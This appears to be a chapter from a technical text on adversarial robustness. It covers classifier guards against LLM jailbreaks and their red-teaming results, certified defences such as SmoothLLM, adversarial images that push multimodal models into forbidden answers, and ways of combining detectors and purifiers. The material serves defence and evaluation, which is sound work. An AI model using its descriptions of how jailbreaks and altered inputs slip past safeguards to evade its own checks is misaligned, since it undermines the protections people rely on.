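A developer can also leave the model as it is and train separate classifiers to block harmful exchanges. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built such a system at Anthropic to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

1. Write a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for example.
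2. Have a language model generate prompts and answers of both kinds, then vary them by translation, rephrasing and known methods of attack.
3. Train one classifier on the prompts and another on the answers.
4. While the protected model writes, score the answer after every token and stop it if the score crosses a threshold.

Step 2 is a form of adversarial training applied to the detector instead of the protected model. Another language model also generates new attacks for the training set.

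According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a method that made it answer all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused many more harmless requests than the later version, to which the 0.38-point increase applies. Anthropic also acknowledges that one method found through a bounty programme worked across many questions.

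Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made three changes. An "exchange classifier" now reads each answer together with its prompt, because an answer can look harmless out of context. A classifier that needs less compute screens all traffic first and passes on only what looks suspicious. In the final system, this first screener is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that the protected model has already computed, so it adds almost no compute.

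Without the probe, the first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes on about 10% of exchanges. Average compute is then 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what it would take to run the second classifier on everything. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of exchanges, which lowers the average to about 0.055, or about one eighth of the average without the probe.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious failures / attack queries | Production traffic refused |
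|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious failure here is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions. The final system had the lowest failure rate, but there were too few failures to establish the ranking. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 failures on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The protected models and some of the questions also differed between tests.

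The reduction in overhead is much clearer. Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at about 1% when used with Claude Opus 4. The improvement in the refusal rate depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%, but the older design's rate was 0.073% in the newer comparison, which would make the drop about a third. Either way, the rate is far below that of the perplexity filter. If one query in 10,000 were an attack and the system caught every one, one in five flagged queries would be an actual attack.

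Such a low rate is possible partly because few people ask about these weapons. Broader restrictions affect many more users. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Flagged requests went to a less capable model instead of being refused, which makes a false alarm less harmful. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology questions at launch because harmful and beneficial biology are hard to tell apart. By August, a rewritten constitution and a retrained classifier had cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%.

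Anthropic calls the harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution a "safety margin". A wider margin blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests, as a stricter threshold does for any detector. Fewer alarms do not always mean a more accurate classifier, because the company can also reduce alarms by permitting more. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards intervened about 60% less often per session than Fable 5's, partly because Anthropic now allowed users to look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic still kept a wide margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up.

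### Proofs for a few changed tokens

Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to an image, but there is no obvious way to add it to a word. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) instead removes tokens at random and certifies robustness to a certain number of token substitutions.

The basic form of this method shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and each vote uses a random ten of them. If an attacker replaces three tokens, the chance that a vote includes none of the three is

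(90 × 89 × 88) / (100 × 99 × 98) = 0.727.

The attacker can therefore influence at most 27.3% of the votes. If 80% of the votes on the original prompt were to refuse, at least 52.7% will still be to refuse, so the refusal stands. With four replaced tokens, the guaranteed share falls below half, to 45.2%, so the certificate covers only three. Using fewer tokens per vote would extend the certificate, but the model would then judge each prompt from even less of its text.

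A certificate that protects one prompt against small edits does not cover the very different prompts an attacker can write from scratch. Such certificates are better suited to tasks where the attacker must preserve the meaning of an original text, such as classifying a passage as positive or negative, where there is one correct label. *CluCERT* (2025), for example, certifies predictions against synonym substitutions, which can otherwise reverse the model's classification.

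SmoothLLM offers a different guarantee, for text added to the end of a request. It makes N copies of the prompt, changes some characters in each at random, and follows the majority of the model's responses. If the changes disable the attack in each copy with probability α, the chance that the defence holds is

Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t), for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

With ten copies, this is 99.4% when α is 0.8 but 36.7% when α is 0.4, which is worse than using one copy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states that the calculation of α assumes the added text is "k-unstable", meaning that it stops working once at least k of its characters change. This guarantee is much weaker than certificates for images, which make no such assumption about how an attack works.

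Long answers are also hard to certify as stable, because changing one token changes the probabilities of all the later ones. A certificate of stability also counts any different word as a failure, even if the new answer is harmless. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) raises these objections in the context of tampered training data, but they apply here too. The paper instead certifies that an attacker cannot cause specified harmful outputs, which is closer to what a developer wants to promise.

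### Altered images

Many language models also accept images, and norm balls still apply to these inputs. An image encoder turns the picture into numbers that the language model processes alongside the text. An attacker can adjust the pixels by gradient steps, as with any image classifier, to make the model describe the image falsely or give a forbidden answer.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) compared encoders in LLaVA, an open model that normally uses an encoder called CLIP. FARE and Sim-CLIP are versions of CLIP adversarially trained to keep their outputs close to the original's, so a developer can swap them into an existing model. AdvXLCLIP was adversarially trained from the start on a very large collection of images and captions, and the researchers trained LLaVA to work with it. The table gives results under their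 strongest attack at an l-infinity radius of 8/255. Caption scores measure similarity to human-written captions and can exceed 100.

| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 13.1% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
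| AdvXLCLIP-L, with further adversarial training of LLaVA | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

AdvXLCLIP performed better than FARE and Sim-CLIP on both clean and attacked images. Malik and colleagues attribute this to its training on images paired with text. The amount of data probably matters too, since FARE and Sim-CLIP were adversarially trained on the much smaller ImageNet.

Adversarial training of the whole system helped only if the encoder was already robust. With ordinary CLIP, such training cut the caption score on clean images from 100.3 to 54.8 and left performance under attack at zero. Even with AdvXLCLIP, adversarial training worked best when the researchers left the encoder unchanged and trained only the parts that process its output. The robust models also produced much less toxic text when the attacker combined an altered image with a harmful request, although their training had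 not included such attacks.

A developer who can't retrain the model can add random noise to each image before it enters the encoder. This raised ordinary CLIP's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, with little loss on clean images. Malik and colleagues call this a "black-box" defence, but their attacker knows the model's parameters and lacks only details of the noise. They do not claim that it works against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence. Adding a warning to the prompt that an image might be altered helped ordinary CLIP very little.

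A robust encoder protects only against small changes to an image. This protection is useful for a service that processes other people's photographs, because an attacker may want the alteration to go unnoticed. However, a user who uploads their own picture can make it show anything, including written instructions, so the operator still needs to screen the model's answers.

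## Combining defences and what they cost one another

Combining defences can add protection when they stop different attacks, as when an operator pairs a robust image encoder with a screen on the model's answers. Two defences against the same attack often add their errors but little protection, because an attacker can search for an input that defeats both.

### Adding up the errors of two detectors

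Suppose two detectors each flag 5% of clean inputs and miss 20% of attacks, and a system rejects any input that either detector flags. The system's error rates depend on how much the detectors' errors overlap.

| Overlap of the errors | Clean inputs rejected | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10% | 0% |
| as expected by chance | 9.75% | 4% |
| complete | 5% | 20% |

Two detectors' errors can overlap to different degrees on clean inputs and attacks. In the worst case, the detectors reject different clean inputs but miss the same attacks. The pair then rejects 10% of clean inputs and still misses 20% of attacks, so the second detector adds only false alarms.

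A fair test should also compare detectors at the same false-positive rate. If a pair of detectors rejects nearly 10% of clean inputs, the test should compare it with a single detector whose threshold is set to reject the same share. If the single detector then misses only 4% of attacks, the second one isn't needed.

Errors that overlap only by chance in a test may overlap much more under a real attack. The 4% is the share of ready-made adversarial examples that happen to get past both detectors. An attacker who knows about the detectors can include them in the loss and search for inputs that evade both.

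### Three combinations of weak defences

*Adversarial Example Defenses* tested this kind of attack on three combined defences in 2017. One combined three CIFAR-10 detectors that different groups had designed separately. Gong's was a network trained to tell clean images from altered ones, Metzen's did the same using the classifier's internal values, and Feinman's used kernel density. The system rejected an image if any of them flagged it. Fooling the classifier alone took an average l2 change of 0.11, and fooling all three detectors as well raised this to 0.18, which people still could not see.

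The researchers also built adversarial examples against one detector at a time and tried them on the other two.

| Built to evade | Also evaded Gong's | Also evaded Metzen's | Also evaded Feinman's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | – |

Feinman's detector was already nearly useless on CIFAR-10, so most attacks would have evaded it anyway. The high figures in the last column therefore do not prove that it shares the others' weaknesses. The low figures in the bottom row are more informative. Gong's and Metzen's detectors stopped about 80% of the examples built against Feinman's, yet an attack on all three detectors at once needed only slightly larger changes than an attack on the classifier alone.

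A second combination, feature squeezing, uses parts intended to complement each other. Reducing the colour levels removes small changes to many pixels, and a median filter removes large changes to a few. On MNIST, evading both took an average change of 4.76, compared with 3.86 for colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, the combination seemed weaker than colour reduction alone, at 0.60 compared with 0.95. It can't really be weaker, because an image that evades the combination must generally also fool the classifier after colour reduction. The attack on colour reduction alone had probably missed smaller changes that would have worked.

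The third combination had a general MNIST classifier vote with a set of specialists, each trained on a subset of the digits. The researchers found images that every relevant classifier gave the same wrong label. The changes had to be 81% larger than those needed to fool a single classifier, but the attack aimed for a randomly chosen label, which is usually harder than causing just any error.

### Related defences fail together

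More recently, Wang and colleagues found that an attack on one purifier also worked on others. Its average success rate was 79.5% across eight purifiers, or 80.4% with the unpurified classifier included. The rate ranged from 58.0% to 96.2% across the purifiers and was 63.6% for DiffPure. The purifiers themselves caused a few of these errors, since DiffPure also caused errors on 4.8% of the clean images.

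An attack's success depends on which purifier the attacker used to build it. Attacks built through a simple mean filter fooled the DiffPure system only 7.4% of the time. The successful attacks were built through a diffusion purifier with just three denoising steps, and they worked on both simple filters and other diffusion purifiers. Adding a filter to a diffusion purifier may therefore do little against an attacker who prepares for the diffusion purifier, which is the stronger of the two.

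Adversarially trained classifiers shared fewer weaknesses. At an l-infinity radius of 4/255, an attack on one fooled another 5.8% of the time on average, while direct attacks succeeded between 14% and 42% of the time. A second robust classifier would therefore stop most attacks built only against the first. Wang and colleagues did not attack two classifiers at once or test whether attacks carry over between different families of defence, such as from purifiers to adversarially trained models. They left out detectors because they did not expect detectors to share weaknesses in the same way, although the 2017 results give some reason to doubt that. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, found that models trained with these methods also share many mistakes.

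### A repair step in front of a robust model

Combining a purifier with adversarial training seems promising because the two work differently. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested nine defences that adjust the input or the model for each classification. Five had been added to an already robust model. Under stronger attacks, robust accuracy fell by 1.0 to 5.5 points for four of the five and did not change for the other. Classification took 2 to 407 times as long.

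The other four defences had been added to models with little or no robustness. They raised robust accuracy, but the best reached only 33.7%. A repair step that helps a weak classifier can therefore be useless or harmful in front of a strong one. However, *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) describes a fixed change to a model's internal features that improved several robust models at least marginally without slowing them down.

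A defender can also use a detector to decide which inputs need repair. *DDAD* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025) compares each batch of images with clean ones, sends batches that look clean straight to the classifier, and purifies the rest. This avoids discarding flagged images and lets most clean images skip the purifier.

Purifying only the inputs that a detector flags can give higher clean accuracy than purifying every input, but lower robust accuracy. In an invented example, suppose a classifier has 95% clean accuracy, and purifying every input lowers this to 90% but gives 45% robust accuracy. If a detector flags 5% of clean inputs and only flagged inputs are purified, clean accuracy would rise to 94.75%. But if 20% of attacks evade the detector and all of them fool the unprotected classifier, robust accuracy would fall to 36%, assuming the purifier does as well as before on the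 rest.

Zhang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect fewer such failures. They prove that the error rate on altered images can exceed the rate on clean ones by at most a certain distance between the two distributions. An attacker who makes altered images statistically similar to clean ones should therefore do less damage. However, their detector estimates a different distance, because the one in the proof is too hard to measure. An attacker may be able to lower the estimate without lowering the true distance, or hide one altered image in a large clean batch. Still, they report better clean and robust accuracy than earlier methods under adaptive white-box attacks.

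### Mixing a robust and an ordinary classifier

A more successful combination gives its two parts different jobs. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, mix the probabilities of an accurate but fragile classifier with those of a robust one:

mixed probability = (1 − α) × ordinary + α × robust, with α at least 0.5.

The ordinary classifier puts all its weight on its first choice, so it adds 1 − α to that class's total and nothing to the others. Suppose α is 0.8, the robust classifier gives "cat" 0.7 and "dog" 0.2, and an attack makes the ordinary classifier answer "dog". The totals are 0.56 for "cat" and 0.36 for "dog", so the answer is still "cat". If the robust classifier had given 0.45 and 0.40, the totals would be 0.36 and 0.52, and the answer would be "dog". In general, the ordinary classifier cannot change the robust classifier's answer if the robust classifier's top two probabilities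 differ by more than (1 − α)/α, which is 0.25 here.

The mixture works because robust classifiers tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. The ordinary classifier can therefore correct many of the robust one's mistakes on clean images. MixedNUTS increases this difference by applying a simple formula to the robust classifier's scores. A quick search finds the formula's three settings, so neither model needs retraining.

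| Dataset | Robust model alone: clean / robust | MixedNUTS: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.27% / 71.07% | 95.19% / 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% / 42.67% | 83.08% / 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 78.92% / 59.56% | 81.48% / 58.50% |

If all errors are equally harmful, the CIFAR-10 mixture is the better choice unless attackers alter more than about 59% of inputs. If errors on attacked inputs are 100 times as harmful, that threshold falls to 1.4%. The mixture's clean accuracy is about 4.3 points below that of the best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison. The average robust CIFAR-10 model in that comparison is 12 points behind.

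The tests included attacks designed for the mixture. The formula can flatten the gradient, so Bai and colleagues let the attacks partly bypass it. The bypass lowered the measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 42.97% to 41.80%. A black-box attack broke 12 images that the gradient attacks had missed without the bypass, but none that they had missed with it. Running both classifiers takes 25% more computation than the robust one alone on CIFAR-10 and about twice as much on ImageNet.

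### How one goal affects another

A purifier can remove the evidence that a detector needs. In the toy example from the first section, an attacker changed the left side of an image from 0.56 to 0.54 and the right side from 0.44 to 0.46, and rounding then made every pixel 0.5. A detector that receives only the rounded image gets a score of −0.1, well outside its rejection band, and accepts the answer "flat". If the system also classifies the image before rounding, it gets "edge", and the disagreement reveals the problem. The detector should therefore have access to the original input.

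*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* applies this comparison to recorded voices and flags a recording if purification changes the system's score too much. Attacks built to survive one purifier gave the system an equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common) of 53.3% with the purifier and 1.2% without it. Such attacks should be easy to detect because they have little effect without purification. For attacks built to survive another purifier, AudioPure, the rates were 10.4% and 8.6%, so the comparison would probably reveal less.

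Ordinary image processing can also spoil this evidence. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) compared a deepfake detector's output before and after filtering an image. This separated altered fakes from unaltered ones almost perfectly, with a ROC-AUC of 0.997. For altered fakes against JPEG-compressed real photographs, the ROC-AUC was 0.530, close to guessing. A website that compresses every upload would have to recalibrate such a detector, and even then it might not work.

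Preprocessing can also invalidate a proof. The plain toy classifier gives the image with values 0.56 and 0.44 a score of 0.14, which certifies an l-infinity radius of 0.035. If the image is rounded first, a change of 0.02 can flip the answer. A certificate for a classifier does not cover a system that changes the input first, so verification has to include the preprocessing. If the preprocessing is random, the same input can get different answers, and the proof must either cover every possible draw or bound the probability of a wrong answer. Denoised smoothing does the latter, which is why it needs so many votes.

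Robust training can make proofs easier if it also simplifies the network. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) started with an adversarially trained MNIST network. At an l-infinity radius of 0.1, a verifier could prove the network's predictions stable for only 19% of the images tested, even with an hour per image. Penalising large weights during training and removing the smallest ones raised the share to 89.13%, with a limit of two minutes per image. Clean accuracy fell only from 99.17% to 98.99%.

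Xiao and colleagues then reduced the number of unstable ReLUs. A ReLU whose input lies between l and u is unstable when l × u is negative, so they added the term

−tanh(1 + l × u)

to the training loss for each ReLU, which pushes l and u towards having the same sign. Verification became another 4 to 13 times faster.

Defences against adversarial examples can also conflict with protections for other purposes. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, found that robust training conflicted with methods for proving who owns a model or its data, and that adjusting the settings did not make both work well. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) surveys pairs of defences and lists some that nobody has yet tested together.

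### Whether to disclose the defence

Fenaux and colleagues asked whether defenders lose security by revealing that their model is defended. Their attacker cannot query the target, so it builds adversarial examples on another model, which may be defended or undefended. Across nine attacks and 181 models, attacks generally worked better when the two models were both defended or both undefended. The table shows the share of ImageNet images that the target got wrong under one attack, VNI-FGSM.

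| Attacker's model | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

Disclosure makes this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds. The defender does best by choosing a defended model. The attacker then uses one too, which results in an error rate of 36.41%.

Secrecy makes it a Nash game, in which both choose without knowing the other's choice. The defender can now keep the attacker guessing by using an undefended model with probability q. The best q makes both of the attacker's options equally good:

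58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q).

This gives q = 21.5% and an error rate of 36.07%, so disclosure raises the defender's error rate by 0.34 points. Over all nine attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, disclosure raised the error rate in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the attacks, disclosure did not raise the error rate on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 0.18 points on ImageNet.

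Those effects are small, but the attacker learned only whether the target was defended. Knowing the type of defence could help more. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an ordinary attack on the classifier succeeded against DiffPure 6.0% of the time, while an attack through another purifier succeeded 63.6% of the time. Keeping the type of defence secret might not prevent this. The attack through a purifier also succeeded 87.6% of the time when the target had no purifier, so an attacker who is unsure can assume that there is one.

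Secrecy also has a drawback that the game leaves out. Outside testers cannot build a proper adaptive attack on a defence they know nothing about, so they may miss a weakness that could lose the defender far more than one point. A defender who wants to keep a design private can still show it to testers under a confidentiality agreement.

### The four goals compared

The figures in this table come from image benchmarks and will differ for other tasks.

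| | Robust classification | Detection | Reconstruction | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of clean accuracy | about 6 points for the most robust CIFAR-10 models, 21 for CIFAR-100 | the clean inputs rejected, often 1% to 5% | 2 to 13 points for eight purifiers on ImageNet | none from the proof itself; 23 points for one network trained to be provable at 8/255 |
| Cost of training | about 9 times the computation per step, often with extra data | from none to a second full network | none if a suitable generative model exists | none for a finished network; certified training for better results |
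| Cost of use | none beyond running the model | usually little computation, but staff time for alarms | little for a simple filter; often tens or hundreds of times the classifier's own running time for more elaborate purifiers | none for proofs made before release; seconds to minutes to prove a new input |
| Access needed | control of training | from inputs alone to internal activations | none to the classifier's parameters | all parameters; only the answers for randomized smoothing |
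| Strength of evidence | years of strong attacks, but no proof | weak; adaptive attacks have beaten most detectors | weak to moderate; better attacks keep lowering the figures | proof, if it covers the deployed system and its rounding |
| Attackers covered | white-box attackers within the trained norm and radius | mainly those who do not know how the detector works | some white-box attackers, in more than one norm | every attacker within the proved set, and none outside it |

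## Choosing a goal: the procedure and four worked cases

No column of that table is best in every row, so the choice depends on the attacker and on what happens after a wrong answer. Some defenders don't need any of the four goals. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks that others had described as "real-world" and identifies two situations in which a robust model is unnecessary. Either a successful attack would not get the attacker what they want, or the defender can largely prevent the harm outside machine learning, for example by restricting what the system may do with a prediction or by auditing predictions afterwards.

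### Five questions in order

1. Can the defender write the permitted changes as a mathematical set? A norm ball, a patch of limited size and a range for each sensor reading all qualify. Without such a set there is nothing to prove, and adversarial training covers only the alterations that the defender thinks to generate. Many real attackers are of this kind. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, an American identity-checking service, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or submitted deepfakes and pictures of others.

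2. Can the defender retrain the model? If so, adversarial training is the default, because it has the longest record against strong attacks. If not, the defender can add a detector, a purifier or randomized smoothing. Verifying the finished network is also possible for someone who has its parameters, but it rarely succeeds on a large network that nobody trained for it.

3. Can someone act on a rejection before the wrong answer would do harm? If so, a detector may be enough. If not, the system must either answer every input correctly or have an automatic response that is safe. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, in *Security of AI-Systems* (2022), rates a system as low-risk on this point if it only makes recommendations to an expert, medium-risk if an expert watches its decisions, and high-risk if it acts alone.

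4. Does anyone require a proof? If so, the size of the network matters most. The German office recommends complete verification for simple ReLU networks of up to 10,000 neurons and six layers, linear bounds for up to 100,000 neurons and ten layers, and probabilistic methods beyond that. Verifiers have improved since 2022, but the limits are still a reasonable first guess. A defender with a larger network can use smoothing or train a new network for certification.

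5. How often will attacks come, and what does each kind of error cost? The answer decides whether a defence is worth its loss of clean accuracy.

The answers can conflict, for example when a regulator wants a proof for a system whose attackers can change anything. The defender then has to prove a narrower claim and deal with the other attacks outside the model.

### The attack rate at which robust training pays

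Let q be the share of inputs that attackers alter, and let an error on an altered input cost k times as much as an ordinary error. In Bunzel's comparison, the best undefended CIFAR-10 model has 99.5% clean accuracy, and the most robust one has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. If the undefended model always fails under attack, the average costs per input are

undefended: (1 − q) × 0.005 + q × k × 1

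defended: (1 − q) × 0.064 + q × k × 0.2472.

The two are equal when (1 − q) × 0.059 = q × k × 0.7528, which gives

q = 0.059 / (0.059 + 0.7528k).

Robust training is therefore worthwhile once attackers alter about 7.3% of inputs if all errors are equally harmful, or 0.078% (about one in 1,280) if an error under attack is 100 times as harmful as other errors. These thresholds are close to those for Bartoldson and colleagues' model. Accounting for the later adaptive attack on the defended model in Bunzel's comparison raises the first threshold only to 7.5%.

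The loss of clean accuracy matters more. Bunzel suggests that a business might accept a two-point loss as an insurance premium, but that a ten-point loss might make a model unusable. With the same robust accuracy and equal costs, the threshold is 2.6% for the two-point loss and 11.7% for the ten-point loss.

An operator who can roughly estimate the attack rate can use the formula to work out how harmful an error under attack would have to be for robust training to be worthwhile. At one attack in 10,000 inputs, it would have to be about 780 times as harmful as an ordinary error. That is plausible for a door lock with face recognition but not for an app that sorts holiday photographs.

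Assuming that the undefended model always fails under attack favours robust training. If a weaker attacker fools it only half the time, the threshold attack rate rises from 7.3% to 18.9% when all errors are weighted equally. If the robust model does no better than the undefended one against the attacks it faces, robust training is not worthwhile at any attack rate. This can happen when attackers use changes that the training did not cover, as the fog test on CIFAR-10 suggests.

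Few operators know their attack rate. A survey of practitioners, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), concluded that security incidents involving machine learning were less common than others. Vassilev and colleagues note that several well-known attacks on malware and e-mail filters were demonstrations by researchers. But a low rate in the past may only mean that nobody had yet found the attack worthwhile.

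If a reviewer checks a random sample of n inputs and finds no attacks, the true attack rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,280 at that confidence therefore takes about 3,800 inputs with no attacks. The reviewer may not see a faint alteration, but can look for images that are easy to classify but that the model got wrong.

### What rules and standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control attacks that use inputs designed to make the model err. The article doesn't specify a norm, radius or minimum robust accuracy, or require a proof, so a provider could rely on any of the four goals. Showing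 that the chosen level is "appropriate" will be hard, and the obvious evidence is a written threat model and adaptive tests.

These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, which Annex III of the Act lists. Remote biometric identification is one example.
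- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, or are such a product themselves, under Annex I.

A system on the market before its date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. If public authorities are the intended users, the provider and the authority have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

Section B of Annex I covers aircraft, cars and, since July 2026, machinery. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that only the few provisions named in Article 2(2) of the Act apply directly to machinery. The high-risk requirements are instead meant to apply to Section B products through each sector's own rules. For aviation, the European Commission must take the requirements "into account" when it writes rules on AI safety components.

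Article 15 will therefore probably not bind any of the four systems below directly. Two are aircraft and car systems, and the other two, a phishing filter and a tool for car-insurance claims, are not among the uses listed in Annex III. A sector regulator or a customer's contract may still require similar evidence.

The international standard for this kind of evidence is ISO/IEC 24029, on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical assessment methods. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods. Both are voluntary and have no application date unless a law or contract refers to them. Neither sets a pass mark, so a supplier who cites the standard has described a test method and still has to report the result.

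The table gives the answers to the five questions for four systems. The flight-advisory networks and the phishing filter come from published studies, and the other two are invented.

| Question | Flight-advisory network | Phishing filter | Bought classifier | Road-sign camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the changes form a set? | yes, ranges of sensor readings | no | only for faint edits | yes, for one sticker of limited size |
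| Can the defender retrain? | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Can someone act in time? | no | yes, but too late for the first visitors | yes, within a day | only the car itself |
| Is a proof required? | yes | no | no | desirable for dangerous signs |
| Attacks and costs | rare, catastrophic | constant, moderate | occasional, limited | rare, severe |

### A small flight-advisory network

VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, advises a pilot every second on whether to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It consists of nine networks with 100 hidden neurons each, and the previous advice determines which one runs. Each takes three inputs: the difference in altitude, the aircraft's own climb rate and the time until the two aircraft meet horizontally. Formal verification is the right goal because the networks are small, their inputs have known ranges, and one error could kill hundreds of people.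 Verifiers have already settled every competition query on the larger ACAS Xu networks.

A proof about a network's advice does not cover what the pilot does with it. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a test of the whole loop, including the pilot's response. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the other aircraft and is descending, 25 seconds before they meet. It must be more than 100 feet above or below the other aircraft at each of the next ten seconds. The verification tool CORA was used to analyse two kinds of pilot, one who always picks the middle of the permitted accelerations and one who always picks the worst.

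| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved safe | proved safe |
| 22.5 | proved safe | violation |
| 25.5 | violation | violation |
| 28.5 | violation | violation |

The test's equations show that violations arise because the same advice can be safe or unsafe depending on how hard the pilot accelerates. Suppose the gap is 129 feet, the aircraft is descending at 22.5 feet per second, and the advice is not to descend. The pilot may then accelerate upwards at between a quarter and a third of gravity. At a quarter, the gap shrinks to 97.7 feet after three seconds, which is unsafe. At the middle of that range, it stays above 102 feet, which is safe.

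At 25.5 feet per second, even an acceleration of a third of gravity from the first second leaves the aircraft only 99.5 feet apart after two seconds. No network could meet the requirement from that starting point, so retraining would not help. The requirement is also stricter than avoiding a collision, because the aircraft are still 23 seconds from meeting horizontally. An engineer has to work out whether each counterexample comes from the advice, the pilot's response or the requirement before deciding what to change.

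The decision is to verify each network first and then the whole loop, using the arithmetic of the onboard computer. For any range of encounters without a proof, the aircraft can fall back on a look-up table of the kind that the ACAS Xu networks replaced. Neither the proofs nor the table protects against a false report of the other aircraft's position, because the advice would be correct for an encounter that isn't happening. The aircraft therefore has to check its sensors separately.

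### A phishing filter with analysts

A phishing page imitates a well-known company's site to steal passwords. The attacker can change anything on the page as long as it still fools visitors, and no norm describes that limit.

The best field evidence comes from Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They studied the commercial detector mentioned in the first section, which combines several models that each analyse a different aspect of a page's appearance. Among 4,600 uncertain pages, they found 100 adversarial ones. These contained only simple image edits, with no sign of the optimised attacks that researchers use. Training a classifier to resist changes of 8/255 per pixel would have targeted a kind of attack that these pages did not use.

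The 100 pages are 2.2% of the uncertain ones. This is not an attack rate, because the detector was confident about most pages and the sample excludes any adversarial page that it confidently passed. Analysts can look for those by checking a random selection of accepted pages.

*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes one such system. Deep-learning models compare each page with the known pages of many brands. If a page closely resembles a brand's page without being identical to it, the system blocks it. If the resemblance is weak, the system lets the page through. Pages in between go to a queue for human operators, whose decisions later help to improve the detector. The company sets the thresholds to limit false alarms. Visitors can open a page while it waits in the queue, so the operators' decision comes too late for the first visitors.

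Some visitors will recognise the fraud themselves. Draganovic and colleagues showed pages from the queue to 126 people without telling them the study was about phishing. Crude pages fooled few of them, but the best fooled nearly everyone. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies with a total of 470 people, who knew they were looking for phishing. Participants spotted the real adversarial pages more easily than ordinary phishing pages. On pages altered in the laboratory, they tended to notice added typos but overlook a changed background. People who said they often visited a brand's site were worse at spotting imitations of it, perhaps because they were overconfident.

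These results suggest that the defender should first retrain on alterations that visitors overlook, because a page that evades the filter but looks wrong to everyone does little harm.

The chosen goal is detection, with analysts labelling the queued pages and regular retraining on their labels. Analysts only have to decide whether a page is phishing, not whether it is adversarial. At two minutes per page, labelling 4,600 pages takes about 153 hours.

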